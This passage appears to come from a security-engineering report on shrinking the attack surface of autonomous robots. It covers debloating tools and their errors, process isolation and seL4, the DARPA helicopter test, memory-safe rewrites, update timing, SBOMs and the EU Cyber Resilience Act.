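| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

These are averages over the programs each tool could process. The first four rows give shares of lines and the last three give shares of functions, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Still, the tools that deleted the most bloat also deleted most of the code the programs needed.

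Some of the mistakes were dangerous:

- In the sorting program, Blade removed the locks that stop two threads from changing the same list at once. A failure might appear only under heavy load.
- In the program that deletes files, Blade removed a check that stops it from following links to the current and parent folders. When Blade ran its tests on the damaged program, it deleted the folder that holds the test system's basic commands.
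- CovA trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress, but left part of the compression code. Asking the trimmed program to compress a file deleted the original without producing a compressed copy.

Tests also rarely trigger the code that handles errors. Cov removed the code that reports a failure to create a folder, because no test made the operating system fail. Bilal and colleagues argue that writing more tests of the usual kind wouldn't solve this, because they change a program's input but not the condition of the machine. On a robot, a tool could delete the code that stops the wheels when the camera fails, because that code never runs while the camera works.

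Java tools make similar mistakes. Klauke, Ponta and colleagues (2025) wrote 59 small test cases covering 13 features of the language for *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools*. All three tools they tried removed code that the tests needed, especially when a program chose which class to load at run time. The tools produced 13 damaged programs, of which nine crashed and four kept running but behaved differently.

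Those four are more worrying. When a tool deletes a class's own version of a method, Java may use the inherited version without raising an error. A robot could then move through narrow aisles using its ordinary method instead of its cautious one. The test cases deliberately covered difficult features, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary programs.

Deleting code can also remove flaws that nobody has found. Zhang and Ali-Eldin traced a PyTorch program running a small image model and found that it needed about 4% of the 273 MB of code in seven libraries. They then used their tool on a login server with the liblzma backdoor, tracing an ordinary login and removing the library code that hadn't run. This disabled the backdoor, and ordinary logins still worked.

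This worked because the harmful code did not run during the trace. The tool also overwrites unused code with an instruction that stops the program, which is safer than letting it continue with a check missing. A moving robot would still need a separate way to stop safely.

### Closing routes to the code

A maker can often make code unreachable without deleting it. Before passing a camera frame to OpenCV, the robot's script could check that the frame starts with the JPEG marker and has the expected width and height. This check would take only a few lines and would keep BMP files from reaching the BMP decoder, even if someone tampered with the camera. It wouldn't stop a valid-looking JPEG that exploits a flaw in the JPEG decoder.

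Turning off unneeded network services has a similar effect, as does accepting connections only from machines that need them. These measures depend on settings, so the maker has to check them again after each update.

### Taking privilege away

The most important guarantee on the warehouse robot is probably that a stranger can't control its wheels. The trusted computing base for that guarantee includes OpenCV, PyTorch, CPython and the kernel, because a flaw in any of them could let an attacker control the wheels. The maker can shrink this base by giving each component only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege).

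For example, the image decoder could run in its own process, without access to files, the network or the motors. The control script would send it a compressed frame, receive an array of pixels, and check the array's size before using it. An attacker who took over the decoder could falsify later images but couldn't directly command the motors.

Suppose the maker isolates 90% of the reachable code in this way. The remaining 10 KLOC, which can still control the motors, have 0.1 expected flaws, so the chance of at least one flaw there is about 10%, down from 63% for all the reachable code. The other 90 KLOC still have 0.9 expected flaws, but an attacker who exploits one of them also needs a flaw in the barrier between the processes to reach the motors.

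How much this helps depends on the barrier. The next table assumes that flaws are independent and that their density is 0.01 per KLOC everywhere.

| Barrier | Reachable code in the barrier | Chance of a flaw in the barrier | Chance of a route to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Any amount | 0% | 10% |
| Small kernel | 10 KLOC | 10% | 15% |
| Large kernel | 500 KLOC | 99% | 63% |

The last column includes both direct attacks on the 10 KLOC and attacks that use two flaws. For the small kernel:

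- chance of a two-flaw route = 0.59 × 0.095 = 0.056
- chance of any route = 1 − (1 − 0.095) × (1 − 0.056) = 0.15

Isolating a process gives almost no benefit when the kernel is large, because an attacker can nearly always find a way through the barrier. In practice, however, a manufacturer that uses Linux can block most of the system calls available to an isolated process, so an attacker can reach much less of the kernel.

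### Critical Linux flaws on a microkernel

On a microkernel, drivers and file systems run as separate programs. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much this design would help against real attacks. They judged what each of the 115 critical Linux CVEs listed by late 2017 would allow in a hypothetical microkernel system with Linux's functions, except for three that had too little information.

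| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the attack | 33 | 29% |
| Prevents the attack only if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the attacker to stopping one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits the damage, but the attacker could still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless devices. A malformed network packet could make the driver copy too much data into memory, which might let an attacker take over the Linux kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker would get only the driver's own limited access. A microkernel wouldn't help against a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, because that driver could replace the software that runs before the kernel when the phone starts.

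Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. One of them, Heiser, helped create seL4, so he was not a neutral judge. For a robot, the figure may be too optimistic, because it counts 43 flaws as no longer critical even though they could still let an attacker read or change data. An attacker who changed the data from a camera driver could hide an obstacle. The estimate also assumes that developers divide the system well and write applications that don't trust every service.

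Isolation software has flaws of its own, including the 12 in the second row. Those 12 were in code for tasks such as managing memory, which even a microkernel has to do.

Sending a message to another program and getting a reply typically takes 500 to 800 processor cycles, which is less than a microsecond at 1 GHz. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces one about every 33,000 microseconds, so this delay would hardly affect the robot. Copying large pictures between programs could take longer, but the programs can share a limited area of memory instead.

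### The helicopter test

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested isolation on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, professional attackers working for DARPA broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which sends instructions to a separate flight computer:

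1. They put the existing Linux software in a virtual machine on the seL4 microkernel. This step alone added no security.
2. They divided the software among several virtual machines and allowed only the necessary messages between them.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-control parts to run outside Linux, in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux.

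The attackers tried again during a flight in February 2017. They had all the source code and administrator rights over the camera's Linux system. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the code for communicating with the flight computer was in a different partition. The attackers compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation. DARPA (2025) reports that its team was confident enough to have two test pilots on board.

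This is strong evidence for isolation because the attackers started with more access than most real attackers would have. But it was a single demonstration, and a team's failure to find a way through doesn't prove that none exists.

The helicopter's mission software also checked the data it received from the camera system. A warehouse robot that steers by one camera has little to check its images against, so it would need an independent safeguard, such as a bumper switch wired to the motors, to limit the harm from false images.

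Industry has continued to work on this approach. Collins Aerospace (2025) described an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

### What a formal proof covers

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, few enough for researchers to prove that the code always behaves as its specification describes. A computer checks the proof. Further proofs establish that, in a suitably configured system, one component can't change or read another's data without permission. A kernel with such proofs should come close to the "perfect" row in the earlier table, but the proofs have limits:

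- They assume that the hardware works correctly. An attacker who replaces the start-up software can take control before seL4 runs.
- They don't cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long another program takes.
- They don't cover the programs that run on seL4. A proved kernel can confine a flawed image decoder but can't correct its output.
- They don't show that the maker chose the right permissions. If the maker gives the decoder access to the motors, seL4 will allow it.

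The helicopter's proofs also had gaps. Researchers had verified a model of the program that sets up the permissions, but not the program's code, and they had verified only some of the code that carries messages between components.

### Rewriting code in a safer language

Rewriting the robot's reachable code in a memory-safe language would mainly prevent memory errors. If memory errors make up 37% of the code's flaws, as they did in the encryption libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied, the expected number of flaws could fall from 1 to 0.63, and the chance of at least one flaw could fall from 63% to 47%.

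The rewrite would lose this advantage if the new code had 59% more flaws of other kinds. With the 17% share that Stenberg estimated for curl, 20% more would be enough. These figures treat all flaws as equally harmful, although memory errors are often among the worst.

Rewritten code can easily have more logic errors than the original, because its programmers may not know about unusual cases that the original handles after years of fixes. A robot maker could therefore use a memory-safe language for new components and rewrite old ones only if they read untrusted data and have a history of memory errors. The old version's tests would help to check the new one, but they wouldn't cover every case.

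### When a library is safer than fewer lines

Writing a small replacement for a library also changes both the number of lines and the density of flaws in them. Suppose a JPEG library has 50 KLOC, camera data can reach 5 of them, and the density is 0.01 flaws per KLOC. The expected number of reachable flaws is then 0.05. A homemade decoder with 1 KLOC, all of it reachable, would be safer only if its density were below 0.05 flaws per KLOC, five times the library's.

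A homemade decoder could easily exceed that limit. It might have had only one reviewer, while thousands of people may have used and tested the library.

Blessing and colleagues advise developers not to write their own encryption code. Only about 27% of the flaws they studied in encryption libraries were mistakes in the cryptography itself. Many others were ordinary programming errors, which a robot maker could also make when writing its own library.

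Blessing and colleagues cite a study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, only 17% of which were in the libraries themselves. Most of the others came from programs that used a library incorrectly. A library with clear instructions and safe default settings may therefore be a better choice than one with slightly fewer lines of code.

Writing code in-house instead of using a library makes more sense when the task is simple and the maker can test the code thoroughly. The robot's maker could reasonably write the loop that rescales pixel values, but not a JPEG decoder. For decoding, the maker could use libjpeg-turbo, an established library, directly instead of installing OpenCV with all its video formats. That would remove a lot of code without adding any untested code.

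### Updating sooner

Prompt updates shorten the time during which attackers can use a published flaw. The average number of published flaws still open on a robot is:

- open flaws = relevant fixes per year × average delay in years

With 12 relevant fixes a year and updates every three months, the average delay is an eighth of a year, so an average of 1.5 published flaws are open at any time. Monthly updates reduce this average to 0.5. If safety testing delays each monthly update by two weeks, the average rises to about 1.

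Skipping the tests can make things worse. On 22 September 2016, OpenSSL's developers released a fix for a low-severity flaw. The fix introduced a critical flaw, a use-after-free that might have let attackers run code, and the developers released another update four days later.

Isolation can reduce the testing needed when a component is replaced. If the image decoder runs in its own process and exchanges data in a fixed way, the maker can replace it without changing the motor control code. The maker would still need to test whether the new decoder produces the same pictures quickly enough, but might not need to retest every movement the robot can make.

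### Component inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product and their versions. When someone publishes a flaw in SQLite, a robot maker with complete SBOMs can quickly find every product that contains an affected version, even if SQLite is inside another package such as TensorFlow.

An SBOM lists software components, but it doesn't fix flaws or show whether an attacker can reach them. It would list FFmpeg for both a robot that plays videos from strangers and one that never opens a video. Someone still has to examine each match, which took about half an hour per case in Shi and colleagues' study. An SBOM can also miss compiled copies of libraries, and the maker has to produce a new one for each release.

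### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

EU law now requires some of this work. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products on the EU market that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, as well as severe security incidents.

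ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident

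Manufacturers send the reports through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA. Organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026), so it includes a robot maker's older machines.

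A manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw just because it has a listed CVE. The maker of the warehouse robot, for example, would have to report the BMP flaw if attackers started exploiting it in the robot, but not if a scanner merely found it.

Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the products' attack surfaces and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also need an SBOM, but it has to cover only "top-level" dependencies. An SBOM that lists only these could leave out the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV.

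The Act doesn't cover every autonomous system:

| System | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Warehouse robot with a network connection | Yes |
| AI agent sold as software to install | Yes |
| AI agent available only as an online service | Generally not, unless a covered product depends on the service and its manufacturer is responsible for it |
| Driverless car under EU vehicle-approval rules | No |
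| Drone | Generally yes, unless it is certified under EU aviation law |
| Robot or drone made only for defence | No |

Carmakers have separate duties. EU vehicle-approval rules require them to manage cybersecurity risks under UN Regulation No. 155, including risks from their suppliers.
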